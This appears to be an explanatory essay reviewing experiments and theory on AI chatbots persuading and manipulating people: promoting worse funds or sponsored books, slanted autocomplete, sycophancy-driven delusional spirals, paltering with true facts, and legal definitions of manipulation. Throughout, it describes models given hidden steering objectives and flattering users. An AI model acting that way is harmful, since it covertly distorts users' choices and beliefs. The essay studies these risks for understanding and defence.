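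The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than the lay advisers, whether they promoted the better fund or the worse one, but the comparison with professionals is less certain. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the small difference between professionals and chatbots in promoting the worse fund was not statistically significant. Most investors sent a single message before deciding, so the chatbots did not need a long exchange.

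The chatbot also swayed investors who would have chosen well on their own. Among those who paid in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did so after the neutrally presented chatbot had promoted the worse fund. Some of them may never have worked out the answer, because the familiar rule of picking the lower management fee happened to give the better fund for this group. The chatbot may have talked them out of following that rule, which is easier than talking someone out of a calculation.

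The stakes were also tiny. By the researchers' formula, taking the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, whatever amount they had chosen to pay in. Few people would check a chatbot's arithmetic for 9 pence. The woman with $1,000 might well check it, but we can't tell from the experiment how much that would protect her. Real fund fees are also harder to compare than the ones in the experiment, and small yearly differences add up to large sums by retirement.

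### A hidden objective and a list of tactics

The researchers gave GPT-5 mini no arguments or persuasion techniques, only the instruction to promote a fund. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had directly tested whether techniques would add anything. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful option was a suspiciously cheap tracker with few or no reviews, available only by pre-order, much like an online scam.

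Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. A neutral version tried to help them. A manipulative version had the hidden objective of steering them toward a particular harmful option. A third version had the same objective plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version, 59.6% with the version that had the list, and 28.3% with the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative version and 35.8% for the neutral one, but the gap is large either way. In the scenarios about personal difficulties, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, respectively.

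Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough, but their manipulative version also had a scoring system that awarded 100 points for the target option, information about the participant's personality, and instructions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The model had probably also learned to use charm and false urgency in training, so the list mostly named tactics it already had, which is probably why the list added so little.

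The sample was also small, averaging fewer than 40 people per group, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit from the list. The preference ratings hint at a benefit for purchases, where the list was associated with larger shifts, but they suggest the opposite for personal difficulties. All the decisions were hypothetical. The fund experiment was much larger and used real money, though in trivial amounts, so it better supports the practical conclusion that an operator who wants to steer customers does not need to know any psychology.

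### Finishing someone's sentence

People can tell when they are being given a recommendation, but writing assistants, which suggest the next few words as a person types, can influence people who think they are only writing down their own views. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

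Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words, all favouring such tests, and could accept one by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant.

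People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be more than 10 points, comparable to the effect of a whole persuasive conversation in the *Science* study. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the shift. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text.

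In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant this time used GPT-4. Participants who had the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not move. Nobody has shown how long the change lasts.

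*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible account of how a suggestion can influence even someone who rejects it. It is based on interviews with 19 people who had just written about social media with an older, deliberately opinionated model. The interviewers replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking. When the writers paused to think, a suggestion appeared within about two seconds, and they began considering whether they agreed with it instead of asking themselves what they thought.

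One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because the criticisms "weren't wrong". Another disagreed with the suggestions and wrote rebuttals, but the assistant had still chosen the topics.

Logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment show the same pattern on a larger scale. Essays written with a critical assistant focused on addiction and bullying, while those written with a favourable one focused on global connections. The average writer took 31% of the text from the assistant but saved only about 7.5% of their writing time, probably because reading and judging suggestions took so long. The interviewed writers still felt in control because they could delete anything, even though they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

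Williams-Ceci and her colleagues did not set out to identify why people's opinions shifted. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. The last explanation best fits the people who accepted none of the suggestions, since people can remember an argument they chose not to use.

### How many people notice

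In the book experiment, only 22.3% of readers reported any bias when the model openly persuaded them, and 14.6% when it tried to avoid notice. Readers who noticed the open persuasion were usually right about which books it favored, since about 80% of those they named were sponsored. The published figures imply that about one reader in ten reported bias even when the model's descriptions were neutral, so concealed persuasion raised little more suspicion than neutral descriptions did.

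In the shopping scenarios of Sabour and colleagues' study, 28.9% of people who had talked to the manipulative AI with a list of tactics mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked about them, compared with 13.2% of those who had talked to the manipulative AI without the list. The list made the manipulation easier to notice but did not make people switch their choices more often. Even so, 78.9% of the people who had talked to the version with the list called it helpful.

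People seem even less suspicious of writing assistants. About three-quarters of the people who received slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The detection rates depend on what people take "bias" to mean. A shopper may notice that a chatbot is promoting one book but not report this as bias, because shops routinely promote products. The low rates therefore don't prove that people failed to notice the promotion, though they do suggest that few recognised it had nothing to do with the book's merits.

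### Labels, warnings and disclosed interests

The book experiment also tested the obvious remedy, which is to tell people that some books are being promoted. With a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant. Disclosure may still have helped, since the published margins of error are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points, but even a reduction that large would have left most of the effect in place.

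The detection score in the labelled group was only 35.1%, even though the books were labelled. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some people do miss labels altogether. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) gave 179 people everyday tasks and one of three chatbots: an ordinary chatbot, one that slipped product suggestions into its answers, or one that also labelled those suggestions. Half the people with labelled adverts said they had not noticed any advertising. Many participants preferred the answers with adverts, which they found friendlier and more helpful, although the adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks.

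Labeling the sponsored book also doesn't restore what the model left out about the other four, which matters if the model steers people mainly by underselling them. An alert reader can discount the praise for the sponsored book, but she still has only a flat sentence about each of the others.

Disclosure in the fund experiment was vaguer. Investors with the bank's chatbot learned that another participant, who stood in for the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. The researchers expected this to make investors more sceptical, but it made no detectable difference, whichever fund the chatbot promoted. An investor who took the disclosure seriously would have known that the advice might be slanted, but not towards which fund, and would still have had to compare the two funds' fees. Naming the fund that triggered the bonus might have worked better,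 though the result for labelled books is not encouraging.

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some writers beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the change in the writers' opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was surprised the advance warning failed, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

Warnings can reduce an AI's influence in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of views that most economists reject. It persuaded people less after a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in a medical setting in which people followed fewer wrong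 suggestions when the researchers stressed how often the AI erred instead of how often it was right.

These results are hard to reduce to a rule. A warning that the AI favours one's political opponents gives a person a motive to resist, which a "Sponsored" label on a novel does not. But the writers also learned that their assistant was slanted, and it didn't help them. Perhaps a warning helps most when a person is judging whether a claim is true, and less when the AI influences which books sound interesting or which topics come to mind. No experiment has yet compared these two situations directly.

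Greubel and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act generally requires a chatbot to reveal that it is an AI, but not whose interests it serves. Instead of relying on disclosure, they propose that firms should not recommend a product when an equivalent one pays at least as much in every case, unless they document a reason specific to the customer. That rule would have stopped the bad advice in their experiment, but it has no obvious counterpart for novels.

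### The customer who likes the book

After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of people in each of the five groups kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had created genuine conviction, but it may only mean that being steered made little difference to people. The sponsored book was picked at random from a handful that matched the reader's request. About two-thirds of all participants also preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so most can't have cared very much which book they had chosen.

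The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, named the sponsored books and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with persuasive models, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat and by an insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. Readers who had seen labels all along gave up their books about as often as the other persuaded readers, so they must have learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels, or at least found it more annoying.

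Most readers stood by their choice, but they could still choose only between that book and a dollar. A reader who now suspected she would have preferred one of the other four could not ask for it. To find out whether the model had changed her choice for the worse, the researchers would have had to show her fair descriptions of all five books and let her choose again.

She may keep the book and love it, and so suffer little or no harm, but the chatbot may still have manipulated her. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues hold, whether it did depends on whether she read and understood a label, even though the chatbot's words and most of their effect would be the same without one. On Noggle's account, the chatbot may well have manipulated her either way, because it left her thinking the other books were duller than they are. His account fits this experiment better, because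 one-sided descriptions best predicted people's choices.

The chatbot differs from a bookseller who adores a novel, talks about it for five minutes and dismisses its neighbours in a sentence. Few customers would call that manipulation, and the bookseller's enthusiasm is informative because it depends on the book. The chatbot's enthusiasm depended on a random draw, so it carried no information about the book, though the reader had every reason to think it did. That is a defect in how she chose, however much she enjoys the result.

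Her enjoyment is also weak evidence that the advice was good. ProMarket, a publication on competition and markets, describes an experiment in which people who used conversational AI for shopping advice spent more money without getting better products. In the fund experiment, where the quality of the advice can be calculated, investors rated the neutrally presented chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit, but most ratings from customers of the misleading chatbot would have given a bank little reason to start one.

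## Can words alone mislead a perfectly rational listener?

Many of the readers who took a sponsored book, and of the investors who took the worse fund, missed something that a more careful person might have caught. Economists and cognitive scientists have tested whether better reasoning would solve the problem by studying an imaginary listener who never reasons badly. They call her a Bayesian, after the rule of probability she follows. She starts with some degree of belief, and each piece of evidence shifts it by exactly as much as it should, given her assumptions about where the evidence came from, but those assumptions can be wrong.

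### The prosecutor's investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He can't lie or hide anything, because the law obliges him to report the full outcome of his investigation. But he designs the investigation, choosing which forensic tests to run, which witnesses to call and what to ask them.

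The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately sloppy investigation. Of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60 of them, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

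The prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases. Evidence can't push a Bayesian in a predictable direction on average, because if the judge expected tomorrow's report to leave her more convinced of guilt, she should already be more convinced. Her belief after the investigation, averaged over all its possible results, must therefore equal the 30% she started with. Suppose a share *q* of cases reached the 50% she needs to convict. Those cases would contribute at least 0.5 × *q* to the average, so 0.5 × *q* can be at most 0.3, and *q* can be at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The prosecutor reaches this limit because his investigation leaves her at exactly 50% in 60 of the 100 cases and at zero in the other 40.

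The prosecutor may not have misled the judge. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 defendants out of 100. After the investigation she is still right about 70, because she acquits 40 innocent people and convicts the 30 guilty ones. The investigation has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, which matters a good deal to the defendants but leaves her no worse off by her own standard. It could not have made her worse off on average, since she could always have ignored it.

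The prosecutor's strategy also depends on the judge having to either convict or acquit. If the woman with $1,000 put all of it into whichever fund seemed better, an adviser could exploit this in the same way, by choosing comparisons just strong enough to change her choice. If she instead divided the money in proportion to her confidence in each fund, no choice of honest comparisons would change the average amount she put into each.

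### A chatbot that agrees

Unlike the judge, who knows how the prosecutor chose his evidence, people who use chatbots usually don't know how the chatbot chose what to mention. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a model of such users to explain delusional spirals, in which someone grows more and more confident in a false belief over a long exchange with a chatbot that keeps confirming it.

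In the model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts at 50%. She then talks to a bot for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, rather like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
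3. The bot picks its reply. With a probability called π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, true or false. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The first user whom Chandra and colleagues studied trusts the bot completely. She assumes that it always reports a random true fact, and she reasons flawlessly from that assumption. A worrying message has a 3/5 chance of turning up if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. One such message raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. A reassuring message cancels a worrying one. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood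 that vaccines are dangerous. She first passes that threshold when she has heard 12 more worrying messages than reassuring ones, which puts her odds at about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

Each time the bot agrees with her, she becomes more likely to repeat the opinion, which gives the bot more chances to agree, even though it favours neither belief.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates (π). With an impartial bot, spirals were very rare. A long run of misleading headlines could still cause one by chance, but under the model's rules the probability is below 0.8%. Spirals were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and the rules imply a rate of roughly 30% at π = 0.5. At π = 1, half of all users spiralled. A bot that always agrees gives the user no information about vaccines, so her first few statements, which are not much better than coin flips, determine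 which belief she ends up certain of.

The researchers simulated a bot that chose claims at random instead of choosing agreeable ones. It caused fewer spirals at every rate above zero. At π = 1, the rules imply a spiral rate of about 23%, less than half that of the sycophantic bot. Agreement therefore does harm beyond the harm done by the false claims it involves.

A survey could easily miss this. If half the users become certain that vaccines are dangerous and half become certain that they are safe, the average belief that vaccines are safe is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove something similar for a related model, in which the bot generates examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user has just proposed. The average belief in each hypothesis across many users stays the same, while individual users grow steadily more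 confident in the one they started with.

It is harder to say how sycophantic real chatbots are. Chandra and colleagues take a rough figure of 50% to 70% from an earlier test of leading models. According to Batista and Griffiths, that test found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but the models dropped a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. The higher figure therefore probably overstates how often a real chatbot behaves like the bot in Chandra and colleagues' model, which will say anything. On the other hand, their model keeps π fixed throughout the conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a later model by Gallacher in which the bot's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, and this feedback makes spirals develop faster.

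### Misleading with true facts

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, trusting users spiralled less often when the bot could not make things up. This bot had to report one of the two facts it had drawn, but it still picked the more agreeable one when it was being sycophantic. The rate of spiralling still rose with π and was already significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1.

True facts can do this even though most facts in the model point towards the truth, because the bot has two to choose from. Each headline has a 40% chance of being worrying, but the chance that at least one of the two is worrying is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. A user who keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous therefore gets a true, worrying headline in 64% of rounds, and since she thinks the headlines are chosen at random, she concludes that the news is mostly bad. At π = 1 the rules imply that about 15%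 of trusting users spiral, compared with half when the bot can lie. Real chatbots have far more than two facts to choose from on most subjects, which makes it easier to find one that supports the user's view.

Batista and Griffiths tested selective truth on 557 people using a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

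With GPT-5.1 running the game in its usual way, 5.9% of participants found the rule. When the chatbot presented random even numbers instead, 29.5% did. Participants with the ordinary chatbot also became more confident, by 5.4 points out of 100, while those who saw random sequences lost 56.8 points, presumably mostly because a sequence like 14-2-40 had ruled out their guess. Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with one that the researchers had told to confirm their guesses. That version also had to follow the true rule, so the examples it misled people with, such as 8-10-12, were valid.

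The puzzle is abstract, and participants had little at stake. The comparison of confidence is also a little less secure because 16.1% of the people who got random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot deliberately confirmed. But the gap in confidence is very large, and it appeared after only three rounds.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for it. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment with 818 people, they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 4.55 points, almost two-thirds less than without the instruction.

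A good part of that improvement came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it started setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Some of the persuasion may still have come from falsehoods, since an AI fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's claims as clearly false, down from 22.8%. But Costello and colleagues think the model was mostly paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing a suspicious detail and leaving out its innocent explanation. Checking such a conversation claim by claim will turn up few errors.

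Truthfulness helped less in the number puzzle because the examples were already true. The facts mostly count against a conspiracy theory, so a model that has to stick to them may find little to support it. Truthfulness therefore gives some protection against wild claims, but much less when there is respectable evidence on both sides, as there usually is in a choice between two funds.

### A user who expects flattery

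Chandra and colleagues also tried changing the user. Their informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but she doesn't know π. She starts by considering every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely, and after each reply she revises her beliefs about the bot and about vaccines together.

| | Bot that can make things up | Bot that reports only true facts |
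|---|---|---|
| Trusting user, π = 1 | 50% spiral | about 15% spiral (implied by the rules) |
| Informed user, any π | under 1.5% spiral | under 1.5% spiral |

Informed users spiralled far less often than trusting ones. The charts for trusting users have a scale that runs to 60%, while those for informed users stop at 1.5%. Sycophancy still had a detectable effect on informed users. When the bot could lie, they spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot if π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but less often once π reached 0.6, because extreme flattery is easy to spot. When the bot stuck to true facts, the rate kept rising with π.

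For informed users, the truthful bot was more dangerous than the lying one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selective truth is harder to detect than fabrication. Another possible explanation is less alarming: the lying bot may have caused fewer spirals because informed users learned nothing from it. A user who catches a bot lying constantly stops listening, so her belief stays near 50% and she can't become certain of anything, true or false. She still learns from a truthful flatterer, and anyone who keeps learning from noisy evidence will occasionally become confident of something false.

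Suppose she knows that the bot is truthful but always picks the more agreeable of two headlines. She says that vaccines are dangerous, and it replies with a worrying headline. The bot could have found one 84% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 64% of the time if they were safe, so the headline should multiply her odds that they are dangerous by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, instead of the trusting user's 1.5. If the bot replies with a reassuring headline, both headlines must have been reassuring. That has a 36% chance if vaccines are safe and a 16% chance if they are dangerous, so it should multiply her odds that they are safe by 2.25. She gives agreement less weight than the trusting user does and disagreement more, as she might with a friend who hates to give bad news.

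The claim in the paper's title that even ideal Bayesians can spiral also appears in The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. "Prove" is too strong for the spiral rates, which come from simulations. The users who spiral in large numbers calculate correctly, but they are wrongly certain that the bot is impartial, and nothing it says can change their minds because the model doesn't let them consider that it might be biased. Batista and Griffiths are more open about the same limitation in their own model, in which a rational user goes wrong if she assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample when they aren't.

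Suppose a rational user with an accurate picture of the bot starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous. If vaccines are in fact safe, the chance that the user ever becomes 99% sure they are dangerous is at most 1 in 99, however long the conversation lasts and however cleverly the bot chooses its words. This follows from the same kind of averaging that limits the prosecutor. Imagine 9,900 such users in a world where vaccines are dangerous and 9,900 in a world where they are safe, with equal numbers because each user starts at 50%. Since these users reason correctly from correct assumptions, at least 99 out of every 100 who become 99% sure of the danger must be right. At most 9,900 can be right, because that is everyone in the dangerous world, so at most 100 of the 9,900 users in the safe world can be wrong.

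The guarantee holds only on average. An informed user is unsure what kind of bot she is talking to, and the limit of 1 in 99 applies across all the kinds she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one at the start. One kind can mislead her more often than that if others mislead her less, which is how some of the simulated rates could exceed 1% without contradicting the mathematics. The less likely she thought a particular kind of bot, the weaker her protection against it. If she gave the bot she has only a 1 in 100 chance, the guarantee no longer rules out that it misleads her every time. The trusting user is the extreme case, since she gave a sycophantic bot no chance at all.

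The remaining result is important, though narrower than the paper's title suggests. Clear thinking does not protect a person who is wrong about her source, but if she is right about it, or at least open-minded, sycophancy can mislead her only slightly more often than bad luck. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increases can be small, but point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. They also describe their ideal users as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That is reasonable for the informed user but wrong for the trusting one, because an ordinary person who is bad at arithmetic but suspicious of flattery might easily do better than the trusting user.

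The starting point of 50% matters too. If an informed user initially gave a bizarre idea a 1 in 10,000 chance, her risk of ever becoming 99% sure of it would be at most about one in a million. Even the trusting user would be fairly safe, because she would hardly ever voice the idea and the bot would mostly agree with her sensible opinions. Documented delusional spirals include beliefs at least that bizarre. The model can explain them only if people reach those beliefs through smaller steps, each of which seemed about as likely as not at the time, or if people bring up ideas they find exciting much more often than ideas they find probable. The second seems very likely, but the model's ideal user doesn't behave that way.

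### Which user do real people resemble?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment that helps answer this question. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, while a control group had no chat. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

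People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, though they should have ended up further apart if they took those arguments at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected people to move further apart. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it much more sycophantic, people converged less but still didn't move apart.

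Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which people who have used chatbots know roughly how much chatbots flatter and adjust for it. If so, more flattery than people are used to should do some harm, and it did. Inexperienced users should also benefit less, which fits the finding that people who used AI less often converged less. The evidence is indirect. Frequent users differ from other people in many ways, and the chatbot gave some opposing arguments and useful facts, which might have helped even people who didn't adjust for flattery.

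This finding is compatible with the number puzzle, in which an ordinary chatbot kept people from the right answer, because the two experiments compared the chatbot with different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice, and Batista and Griffiths compared it with a fair sample of examples. A slanted source can easily be better than no advice and much worse than an impartial source. People solving the puzzle also had no reason to suspect that the examples were slanted, and they seem to have behaved much like the trusting user.

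We can infer little about spirals from either experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot usually wrote about two sentences at a time on a decision that was new to people, while the user in Chandra and colleagues' model discusses one question for 100 rounds. An average improvement can also occur even if a few people are seriously harmed. Suspicion alone may not be enough to stop a spiral. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who kept spiralling after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, which the informed user in the model would very rarely do.

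A user could also protect herself by checking the chatbot's answers, sensibly starting with the surprising ones. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that checking this way can backfire. In their model, a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable as it advertises, and the user doesn't know how reliable it really is on her subject. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers towards what she already believes, even though agreement itself earns it nothing. If she checks all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating away from her beliefs. No pattern of checking in their model makes truthful answers the company's best policy.

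## Does an AI need goals of its own to manipulate people?

The bot in Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spirals has no aim of convincing anyone. Some people will find this reassuring, and argue that a language model can misinform people but can't manipulate them. A con man wants his victim's money, so he looks for someone lonely, finds out what she is afraid of, changes his story when she doubts it, and hides his aim because she would leave if she knew. A language model, they would say, wants nothing and gains nothing if the woman with $1,000 buys the riskier fund. It produces text that is likely to follow the text before it. She may lose money by relying on false text, but a misprinted train timetable can also make someone miss a wedding, and nobody would accuse the timetable of manipulating him.

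Common definitions of manipulation support the argument that it requires a goal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness or understanding. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) includes intention and incentive among the components of manipulation, so he has to answer the objection that an AI has neither.

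The argument claims that influence without a goal doesn't count as manipulation, and that such influence does less harm. Either claim could be true without the other, so influence that doesn't meet the definition of manipulation could still do just as much harm.

### Four criteria and a disputed one

Carroll and colleagues found that definitions of manipulation differ in which of four criteria they require: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

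Suppose engineers train a recommender system, which chooses the videos a viewer sees, to collect clicks. What it shows today may change what the viewer likes tomorrow, and therefore how often they click. Carroll and colleagues treat this causal path from the system's choices, through the viewer's tastes, to its reward as an incentive to influence the viewer, but they consider such an incentive neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. The system may never learn to exploit it, and a system with randomly chosen internal numbers could, by extraordinary luck, manipulate someone without having any incentive to do so.

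Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. Harm is harder to assess, because it depends on a comparison. People change anyway, and comparing a viewer with his former self would count even the effect of a good documentary as harm. Comparing him with the person he would have become without the recommender requires deciding what he would have watched instead, perhaps random videos or a competitor's. Some systems are also meant to influence people, such as a program that chooses maths exercises, which is useless unless it changes what students believe about maths.

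The argument that an AI without goals cannot manipulate people depends mostly on intent, which Carroll and colleagues define without reference to minds. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They also describe a stricter definition by their co-author Henry Ashton, inspired by criminal law. Under Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

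Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to sell the riskier fund, and the chatbot keeps bringing up the customer's brother. The chatbot could have left him out, and it can observe the result when she writes that she has made up her mind. It is harder to establish whether the chatbot foresees the effect, because nobody can simply look up a language model's expectations among its internal numbers. Whether the sale benefits the chatbot depends on whether an instruction counts as its objective.

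A test of behaviour may be more practical. Carroll and colleagues suggest changing how the world responds to the system and watching whether it adapts. If customers started to buy less whenever the chatbot mentioned their relatives, and it then stopped mentioning them, this would suggest that it had brought up the brother to make the sale. A system could pass this test without desiring anything, so observing that language models have no desires is not enough to support the argument.

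Philosophers who keep the ordinary meaning of intention disagree about whether manipulation requires it. Susser and colleagues say it does. Marcia Baron holds that a person can manipulate others just by intending some aim and being reckless about how to achieve it. A salesman who says whatever closes the sale fits her description even if he has never thought of manipulating anyone.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) goes further, arguing that influence is manipulative if it serves some aim and the choice of method isn't explained by a wish to show the person reasons. He calls this indifference. The aim doesn't have to be anybody's intention; it can be a function, in the sense that even a simple tool has one. Klenk gives the example of a website owner who switches on automated testing, which shows visitors different versions of a page and keeps whichever sells most.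 The winning version may well contain a familiar trick, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel, though the owner wanted sales and may never have looked at the page.

Klenk recognizes that the main difficulty with his account is that it might count every language model as manipulative, however good its advice, because a system that merely predicts text never chooses its words to reveal reasons. He suggests comparing a model's reply with the one it would have given if the aim had been to show this particular person the relevant reasons. For the two funds, that reply would describe the good and bad years of both and wouldn't mention the brother. Nobody has to look inside the model to make this comparison, but a chatbot that got a fee wrong by accident would also fail it.

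Carroll and colleagues have a similar worry about leaving intent out altogether. A system trying replies at random during training may produce a manipulative one once, and it seems too broad to call that manipulation. The serious cases differ from these accidents because the behavior is consistent. The chatbot in the book experiment, for example, consistently praised whichever book the random draw had picked. Anyone who reserves the word "manipulation" for beings with intentions will still need another word, nearly as negative, for what that chatbot did to its readers.

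Intention matters more when deciding who is responsible for the result. Krook proposes looking for that intention in the people who designed the system. He borrows a case from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which a hunter shoots at a deer knowing he is also likely to hit the king. The hunter indirectly intends the king's death. In the same way, developers who set out to make a chatbot that people befriend may indirectly intend that lonely users spend their evenings with it. For negligence, it is enough that the developers could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

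### Objective or effect

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act also makes no reference to what a machine wants. It applies only if four conditions all hold. First, someone must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Third, these techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they decide differently. Fourth, that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

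Lawmakers added the reference to effects during the negotiations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, they did so to extend the ban beyond systems intended to change behaviour. The reference was already in the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) examines.

The word "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban seems to require intent. Krook thinks proving a chatbot purposefully manipulated someone would be exceptionally hard. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, adopt a looser reading. A technique counts as purposeful if its designers meant it to undermine people's free choice, or if it "objectively" aims to do so. The ban therefore covers AI systems that manipulate people "without any human intending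 them to do so". The Commission attributes such cases to manipulative training data, citing Carroll and colleagues, or to training on human feedback. The objective can even be the system's own, meaning an implicit one that nobody programmed.

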